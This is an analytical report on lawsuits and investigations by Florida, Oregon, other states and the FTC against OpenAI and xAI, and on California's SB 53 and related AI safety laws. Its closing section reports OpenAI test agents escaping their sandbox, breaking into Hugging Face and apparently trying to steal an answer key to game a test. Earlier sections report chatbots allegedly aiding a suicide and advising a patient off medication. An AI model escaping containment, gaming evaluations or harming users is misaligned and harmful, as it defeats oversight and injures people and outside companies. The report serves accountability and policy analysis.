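The state therefore has to identify something OpenAI told consumers, or a danger it didn't mention, and show that this left people with a false impression. Florida also argues that safety is material, meaning that it affects whether people, including minors, use ChatGPT or pay for it. It is enough for the state to show that the claim was likely to mislead people to their detriment. It doesn't have to find a parent who let a child use ChatGPT because of an advertisement and then saw the child come to harm.

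A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida can seek this penalty for a first offence, unlike the FTC in the case of the car dealer Greenway. The state's lawyers don't say how many violations they count. If a court counted one for each of 100,000 users, the maximum would be $1 billion.

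One of the statements Florida relies on is "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which OpenAI posted on LinkedIn. The word "helps" makes the statement difficult to disprove, because safeguards can help and still sometimes fail, just as seat belts help keep people safe even though some people die wearing them. To prove the statement misleading, Florida probably needs evidence of how often the safeguards fail as well as accounts of the worst cases.

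Few consumers had heard of the White House commitments, but OpenAI aimed its message about teenagers at families. Florida also has to prove only that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI led people to believe, not that the company skipped a test it had promised to run.

### From warnings to private lawsuits

Officials began with warnings. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI, about the dangers of chatbots for children. Reuters had recently reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. The attorneys general warned that they would hold companies accountable for knowingly harming children. The letter imposed no penalty, but it would make it harder for the companies to claim later that they hadn't known of the danger.

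On 11 September, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots and limited harm to young users. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and the companies did not have to make their answers public.

Families were already suing. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot helped him plan his death and discouraged him from leaving signs that might have led someone to stop him. They sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August, the day after the attorneys general's letter. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and breach of California's unfair competition law.

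OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT, that its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's permission, and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. The last point, if true, is relevant but not decisive, because a chatbot can give a helpline number and still make things worse in the same conversation. No judgment in the case appears to be public.

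More families have sued since. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three cases from October 2026, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two by people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Another suit, over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, uses one of OpenAI's publications. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents allege ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication.

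The family's lawyers point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. It doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but it gives less weight to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the limit Wan needed. This could help show that a safer design was feasible, but it doesn't make the Model Spec a false statement. An OpenAI spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model that the company has since discontinued. OpenAI had not yet answered in court.

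These families have to prove that ChatGPT helped cause a particular death or illness. A state suing over deception doesn't have to prove that for some of its claims, but it has to avoid relying too heavily on deaths or illnesses whose causes are still in dispute.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Altman himself. His complaint opens with a reference to OpenAI's page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." He then quotes or describes a range of marketing:

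- OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission".
- It told parents on LinkedIn that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default.
- Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".
- Advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and social media posts promote it for managing healthcare. Florida objects that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

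Courts often treat vague praise as sales talk that no reasonable person would take literally. Altman's line about experts, and perhaps the statement about OpenAI's mission, could count as sales talk. The claim about teenagers is specific enough to be Florida's best example, although Florida doesn't show when OpenAI first made it. If OpenAI first posted it after Raine's death, the claim can't have misled his family.

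The ten counts go well beyond deception:

| Count | Claim | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair practices | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate testing, warnings or age checks |
| II | Unconscionable practices | Users, including children, had to accept terms they could not negotiate or properly understand |
| III | Deceptive practices | OpenAI gave false assurances about safety, reliability and testing |
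| IV | Unfair practices involving children's data | OpenAI collected data from under-13s without verified parental consent |
| V and VI | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI and Altman ignored known risks and their own scientists' warnings |
| VII and VIII | Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness | ChatGPT had a defective design and inadequate warnings |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI falsely claimed that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
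| X | Public nuisance | ChatGPT harms public health and safety in Florida |

Every count except the ninth names Altman as well as the company. A chief executive isn't automatically liable for what a company does, so Florida has to connect him to the conduct. It alleges that he directed safety policy, chose which features went into ChatGPT and personally overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. If the state proves this, Altman could owe penalties and damages himself, a risk that none of the voluntary commitments created for executives. The state gives no separate source for the allegation that he overruled safety staff.

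Florida also uses older disputes over OpenAI's safety promises as evidence. It alleges that the superalignment team received 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute instead of the promised 20 percent, and quotes a researcher who told the New Yorker that most of that compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Florida dates the pledge to 2022, but OpenAI announced it in July 2023. The complaint also covers the single week of testing for GPT-4o, the model Raine used.

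Florida can put the broken-promise allegations to a new use. Without settling what 20 percent meant, it can use the dispute to argue that OpenAI knew it was neglecting safety while advertising it. But the argument has gaps. Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, yet none of the marketing it quotes mentions testing. Florida also acknowledges that the team that had to rush its work on GPT-4o was testing for catastrophic risks, so longer tests might not have shown how the chatbot would respond to a suicidal teenager.

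Much of the evidence is second-hand. Florida takes its account of Raine's conversations from his parents' complaint, and many of its allegations about Altman from one New Yorker article. If the case goes forward, the state can demand OpenAI's internal records, which might confirm or contradict these accounts.

The one known ruling decided which court would hear Florida's case against OpenAI. A defendant can move a state lawsuit to federal court if it raises a federal claim. Florida had cited the federal law on children's online privacy, but its lawyers wrote in the complaint that they were bringing only state claims. Dickerson (2026) reported in September, in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, that a federal judge had sent the case back to state court. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

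Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until trial. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), he wanted OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, stop marketing it as safe or accurate, and warn users of its risks at every login. He also asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. He argued that because the consumer statute authorises injunctions, the state has to show only that it is likely to win, not that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

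The ban on marketing ChatGPT as safe follows naturally from a deception claim. Halting model development goes much further, because OpenAI builds its models outside Florida and the attack on Hugging Face, which Uthmeier cites, didn't involve an advertisement misleading a consumer. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". But Altman had supported slowing down the whole industry, not an order against his company alone.

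OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. No decision on the injunction appears to be public.

Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation, opened after prosecutors read the chat logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime."

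### The other state suits

The table lists the states known to have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. It leaves out California, whose suit of 16 November 2026 concerns the safety of model testing.

| State | Filed | Main theory |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | Unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October 2026, each in its own state court | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that endangered children and vulnerable adults |
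| Oregon | 17 November 2026 | Unlawful trade practices, negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance |
| Texas | 2026, after Florida (exact date unclear) | Deceptive trade practices |

Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, link the October suits to the lack of federal AI rules, writing that the eight attorneys general "did not wait for" such rules. The attorneys general allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Boone reports that OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

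Separate suits make it harder for OpenAI to end the dispute with one victory, since a win in Idaho wouldn't bind a judge in Iowa. They also expose the company to several sets of penalties and conflicting orders. OpenAI has made this part of its defence. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* quotes a company statement calling for state policies that "apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company".

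Texas's suit appears to borrow from Florida's. Both name Altman, contrast OpenAI's nonprofit origins with its commercial growth, and complain that professionals have "suffered public humiliation" after relying on ChatGPT's mistakes. The suits therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The issue still crosses party lines, despite President Trump's opposition to regulating AI. Arizona and Oregon have Democratic attorneys general, and the other nine states have Republican ones.

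Oregon has the clearest test evidence of how ChatGPT's safeguards perform. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026), a repost that is detailed but hostile to the suit, reports that the state cites tests of ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, ran more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In a quarter of them, the chatbot did not offer a hotline, a named professional or a general medical resource. This failure rate is easier to compare with a claim of safety by default than any single tragedy is, but the group chose the prompts, which may not represent ordinary use.

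Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion, plus civil penalties for wilful violations. It calculated the figure from the number of children in the state who use ChatGPT or have access to it, a much larger group than the children it may have harmed. The state will have to prove the amount at trial. Oregon also quotes Altman's remark that "[p]eople rely on ChatGPT too much" to show that he knew of the problem.

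OpenAI has added parental controls, age prediction and other safeguards since Raine's parents sued. It can cite these changes as evidence of good faith, but the states can argue that it could have made them earlier. Oregon alleges that until August 2026 children over 13 could still open an account without confirmed parental permission.

### Grok and sexualised images

The biggest investigations of xAI's chatbot, Grok, have a different legal basis. In early January 2026, X users were using Grok to turn photographs of real women into sexualised images, and some of the results appeared to show children. Creating or sharing some of these images can itself be illegal, so authorities could act without proving that xAI had made a false claim about safety.

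Bonta opened an investigation in California on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later, demanding that it stop producing and distributing the illegal material. Such a letter threatens legal action but isn't a court order. X had already limited image generation to paying users, and on the day Bonta announced his investigation it said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

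Foreign governments moved at least as fast. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January, the British media regulator, Ofcom, began a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. On 26 January, the European Commission began investigating whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features. It acted under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 percent of annual worldwide turnover.

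It is unclear whether any of these investigations had led to a fine by early December 2026. The temporary bans had an immediate effect, unlike the state suits against OpenAI so far, because a government that can block a service doesn't have to wait for a trial.

### The federal inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The most detailed account comes from an anonymous source cited in *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express. The source said the agency would examine whether the companies had used unfair or deceptive practices, would probably look at harm from AI systems that escaped their developers' control, and intended to seek testimony from top executives. The agency had taken its first steps before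 OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack in July.

According to CBS News, the FTC's October demands to both companies covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and the agency planned to subpoena other organisations later. Unlike the 2025 orders, these demands are part of an investigation of possible violations. The agency has not said publicly which statements or incidents it considers suspect.

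The break-ins might fit the law on unfair practices better than the law on deception. A company whose servers an AI agent has hacked can point to a real injury that it had no easy way to avoid, the kind of proof FTC chair Andrew Ferguson demanded in his Rytr dissent. A deception case would require a misleading claim to customers about how well the developer controlled its agents.

Ferguson has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. At an event in September, he also compared AI to a tool that does what someone tells it to. The comparison works less well for agents that broke into Hugging Face without instructions to attack it.

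ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties. The agency can seek them immediately for breaches of its children's privacy rule, so its questions about privacy could cost the companies more than its questions about safety claims. The FTC had already investigated OpenAI in 2023, when it sent the company a 20-page letter about its security practices, handling of personal data and model development, but no enforcement action from that inquiry appears to be public.

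## How documented lapses were used to argue for binding laws

Consumer law lets officials punish a company for misleading people about safety, but it does not require the company to test its models or publish the results. Legislatures can impose that duty, and California, New York and Illinois did so for the largest AI developers in 2025 and 2026. Supporters of these laws often pointed to promises that companies might not keep. Specific lapses shaped a few clauses, but there is less evidence that they persuaded legislators to pass the laws.

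### The failure of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Leike's resignation and the reports about OpenAI's compute and exit contracts came three months later, so they cannot have prompted the bill.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. For a first violation, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour. Amendments in June 2024 added a requirement for outside audits starting in 2028.

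The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with three paragraphs from the "Right to Warn" letter, then two weeks old. Committee staff wrote that the bill would strengthen companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. They also argued that it would cost developers little, because its risk assessments matched procedures that the developers "already claim to implement".

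Senator Scott Wiener made a similar argument in August, saying in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". Supporters were therefore using the voluntary promises mainly to show that the law was reasonable. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted a federal law, was blunter. On the day the five senators wrote to OpenAI about its rushed tests, the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that voluntary commitments "have not always been honored".

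Opponents of SB 1047 could point to the same promises, since Google, Meta and OpenAI had already told the Biden administration they would manage AI risks. Fortune (2024) noted that the bill would introduce legal obligations, which was the difference that mattered to supporters. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Senator Wiener in August to oppose the bill. According to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, a short summary and so a weak source, Wiener replied that OpenAI had criticised no specific provision and had argued for federal action instead.

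Legislators softened the bill that month to ease the industry's fears, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Anthropic's Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes, but Newsom vetoed it in September.

He clearly did not think voluntary promises were enough, since he wrote in his veto message that California must adopt safety protocols and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. Four months of damaging stories about OpenAI did not provide that analysis, because they were evidence of the company's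 conduct and not of what its models could do.

### What SB 53 took from the record

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by three academics and policy experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which at first provided only for a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). In July, Wiener added requirements to publish safety protocols and test results.

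SB 53's whistleblower section has the clearest connection to an earlier complaint. The working group observed that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. "Right to Warn" had made much the same point a year before. SB 53 therefore protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no other rule.

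The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed this, arguing that existing protections were "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal" so that everyone knew which reports counted. They lost that argument, but late amendments removed contractors from the section, leaving outside testers unprotected. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener to explain the changes, he said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved.

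Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro played a less direct part. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoted the model card for its findings, not its lateness. Google reported in the card that the model had passed an early warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The analysis also quoted OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, which described the models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. It used both cards to argue that every large developer should disclose its thresholds.

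A journalist made the other connection in *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, which mentions the bill alongside Google's delay and OpenAI's decision not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. The article describes the delay as "months", but the first model card took 22 days. Even so, the final law closely fits the Gemini case.

| Earlier lapse or complaint | Closest provision in SB 53 | Evidence of a connection |
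|---|---|---|
| Exit contracts and the "Right to Warn" letter | Protection for some staff who report catastrophic dangers | Strong: the working group described the gap and staff quoted it |
| Late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | A report on each new frontier model by the time of release | Moderate: a journalist made the link, while staff cited the card for another reason |
| Google's silence about outside testers | The report must state how far outside evaluators took part | The wording fits |
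| Anthropic's unannounced deletion of White House commitments | Companies must publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks | Loose: the deleted text was not a safety framework |
| OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge | None | None |
| One week of testing for GPT-4o | None that sets a minimum time | None |

The two cases that the senators pursued hardest in 2024 are the ones with no matching requirement in SB 53. A company could still be in breach if it did less testing than its own framework promised, but SB 53 lets the company decide whether to make that promise.

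According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), nobody at the final committee hearing on 11 September 2025 named a company that had broken a safety commitment. Adam Billen of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said it would be the first to hold companies to their promises on testing and transparency. As evidence that the industry was falling short, he cited a recent letter from Attorney General Bonta to a large AI developer. This was probably the 5 September warning to OpenAI about the safety of young ChatGPT users, which had little to do with the catastrophic risks the bill covers.

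Wiener told the committee that the companies had "all made those commitments" and that the bill only asked them to be transparent. In an interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, he said more frankly that the public should not trust the industry to regulate itself. He added that he was not "casting aspersions on anyone" and that the problem was capitalism. This argument does not depend on any company having broken a commitment.

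The legislature also cut the independent audits, the provision that best answered the critics' main complaint, that each company judges its own risks. In July, staff had compared self-assessment to students grading their own exams, and Wiener had agreed to require audits from 2030. That requirement was gone by September, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025). The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million. The committee passed this version by 12 votes to 1, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

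### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before California's passed SB 53. The version of RAISE that the California staff described in July 2025 was tougher than SB 53. It gave developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a serious incident, required independent audits, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

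New York's RAISE bill visibly influenced SB 53. After staff noted its 72-hour reporting deadline, Wiener agreed that developers should report life-threatening incidents within 24 hours. Staff also cited RAISE when they recommended audits. These changes came from comparing the two bills, not from a particular company's lapse.

In October 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had still not signed RAISE. That month MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that matching laws in two large states might better withstand federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Hochul later approved RAISE, and Wiener's office then said that New York had built on SB 53. That could be true of the final law, but New York's legislators voted before California's did.

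Illinois went further on audits. SB 315, sponsored by Representative Daniel Didech and signed in July 2026, was the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. An independent auditor could have helped to settle that year's dispute over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the idea of requiring audits was older than the dispute. It had already appeared in SB 1047 in June 2024, in RAISE and in a draft of SB 53. The legislators had also almost certainly settled the text of SB 315 before anyone knew about the Hugging Face attack that July.

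### Calls for federal law in 2026

The break-in greatly strengthened the argument that lapses justified binding laws, because earlier cases had mostly concerned late documents or tests that critics thought too short.

On 4 September 2026, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". They asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with outsiders verifying compliance. This was an odd request from legislators who had spent two years arguing that voluntary promises were not enough. They said the pact would not replace legislation, and that companies should act while governments worked to catch up. By asking for it, they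 also tacitly admitted that their own laws did not control how fast companies build new models.

That month Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general sent Congress a letter urging it to regulate large AI models immediately. The California Department of Justice, which Bonta runs, says the letter cited "critical cyber safety incidents at multiple frontier AI labs" and warnings from insiders. None of the other campaigns used documented failures as directly. But the officials cited security incidents and did not need to show that a company had broken a pledge.

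OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. It had already preferred federal action when it opposed SB 1047, so its position had changed less than it might seem. A national standard could also spare it from complying with different laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bonta wants federal rules too, but he has opposed what his office counts as three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. He would accept a law that set a national minimum but not one that replaced the state laws.

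President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation in favor of the voluntary White House Accord. Congress does not appear to have passed any law on frontier AI safety by early December. The incidents had led the attorneys general and the company they complained about to make similar requests, but had not changed the position of the president, whose signature a bill would normally need.

### Did the lapses cause the laws?

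The timing suggests that lapses were not decisive. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when the complaints about OpenAI were fresh and prominent, then signed SB 53 a year later, when its supporters barely mentioned them. The bigger difference was in the bills' contents. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no new regulator. The California Governor's Office (2025) also presented it as following the expert report Newsom had commissioned. He had promised in his veto message to act, so California would probably have passed some transparency law even if Google had published its model card on time.

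Companies' interest in a common standard is better documented as a cause. Anthropic told the committee that without SB 53, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. The company would have preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. Senator Scott Wiener made the same case in his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, which says the bill would create "a level playing field", and so did Encode AI. A company that already publishes its test results has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do so too.

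Public opinion is harder to assess. Nathan Calvin, then at a group that sponsored SB 1047, said in 2024 that the vast majority of Californians supported the bill, but gave no figure in that statement, and the bill was still vetoed. Legislators were also thinking about social media. Billen warned that AI was going down the same unregulated path as social media, and Wiener noted that Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law.

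The documented lapses probably had the most influence on the details of the legislation. Without the exit contracts and the employees' letter, business groups could have defeated the whistleblower section more easily, because new protection for staff is hard to justify unless there is evidence of a gap in existing protection.

### The case against arguing from lapses

Opponents of these laws can reasonably object that a handful of lapses does not show that voluntary commitments fail, just as speeding does not show that speed limits are useless. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since companies that publish a lot are the easiest for outsiders to criticise. OpenAI features in most of the recurring disputes, yet Wang and colleagues gave it the highest score of any signatory to the White House commitments. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI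 and Microsoft had already adopted similar practices. If so, a law might add paperwork without much safety. The business groups raised a similar concern when they objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

The groups also argued that SB 53 would miss some of the danger because its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that smaller firms can build powerful models. The working group had raised the same concern about company size.

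The first objection is weaker than it looks, because eight of the 20 Seoul signatories failed to publish their safety frameworks on time, which is too many to call a few exceptions. Police also enforce speed limits, whereas nobody had the authority to make those eight companies publish anything. Anthropic's warning about competition is another reason to legislate, even if most companies are behaving well now.

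The objection is stronger against stricter laws. A late model card or a short test is good evidence for requiring companies to publish on time, but it does not show that a state should license models or decide which ones companies may release. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence for those rules. It also happened more than six months after SB 53 took effect, so it counts against relying on promises or on transparency laws alone.

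## The first transparency laws and California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The state's lawyers built the case on two laws much older than SB 53, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisance. SB 53 had looked like an obvious basis for a case because it requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, and it had been in force for just over six months when the attack happened.

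### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, such as OpenAI, that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

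The law adds four other main duties:

- When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on it at or before the release. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part.
- No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about its compliance with its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.
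- A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
- A large developer must send the same office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

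Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The penalties apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Midas Project can send the attorney general a complaint, but it can't sue a company under this law. SB 53's enforcement section doesn't provide for court orders to change a company's conduct.

The law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes SB 53 as imposing both safety and disclosure requirements. The disclosure requirements are firmer, because each company chooses its own safety thresholds. A large developer must publish a framework and can owe a penalty for ignoring it, so critics quoted in SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way* aren't quite right that the law relies mostly on voluntary disclosure. But a vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one,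 so SB 53 may discourage precise promises.

### The laws in New York, Illinois and the EU

| Law | Start | Main difference from SB 53 | Maximum fine | Known enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None, as it is not yet in force |
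| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026; start date unclear | Developers must hire independent safety auditors | Unclear | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents, test models and restrict their sale | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine |

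New York's fines are a tenth of those in the bill its legislature first passed. The final law also resembles SB 53 more closely than that bill did, which makes it easier for companies to comply with both laws.

The EU's rules are broader. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, though some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign.

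The European Commission can impose the largest fines of any authority in the table, but it gained that power only weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which could limit its use against OpenAI because at least one of the models in the attack was unreleased.

### The first test: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI had launched with a "High" rating for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place all the safeguards the rating called for.

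The Preparedness Framework distinguishes misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, from misalignment, in which the model acts against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project's complaint was about misalignment. The framework calls for safeguards against it before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. These safeguards should stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

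OpenAI read the requirement more narrowly than The Midas Project did. In the model's system card, it argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in its tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

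The critics' reading fits the text better, because the framework lists misalignment safeguards among those for High cyber capability and doesn't mention autonomy there. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had campaigned for SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release. SB 53 would have allowed that if the company published the new version and its reasons.

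OpenAI's claim about autonomy is also hard to check. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led a benchmark that measures how long a task an AI can complete on its own. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's finding, but it doesn't prove that the newer model met OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, which SB 53 lets OpenAI write.

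The dispute could also involve SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If the framework required safeguards that OpenAI had not activated, the system card's statement that the company was activating them could have misled readers. OpenAI would probably answer that it sincerely believed its reading of the framework, and the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might then protect it.

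Bonta's office declined to say whether it was investigating and appears to have taken no public action over the model by early December. Outsiders can't tell whether it found the wording too unclear, settled the matter privately or never opened a case. A single violation would have cost OpenAI at most $1 million.

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex looks more important in hindsight because it was about safeguards against a model acting on its own. There is no public evidence that the missing safeguards, or this model, contributed to the attack five months later.

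### The Hugging Face attack and the states' first response

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They carried out more than 17,000 actions, according to Hugging Face's interim report, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) cited in a letter to OpenAI.

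The agents harmed an outside company during a safety test, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have told them to attack it. Iowa's lawyers described the break-in as an attempt to steal an answer key so that the model could cheat on the test. METR, which examined some of OpenAI's records, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

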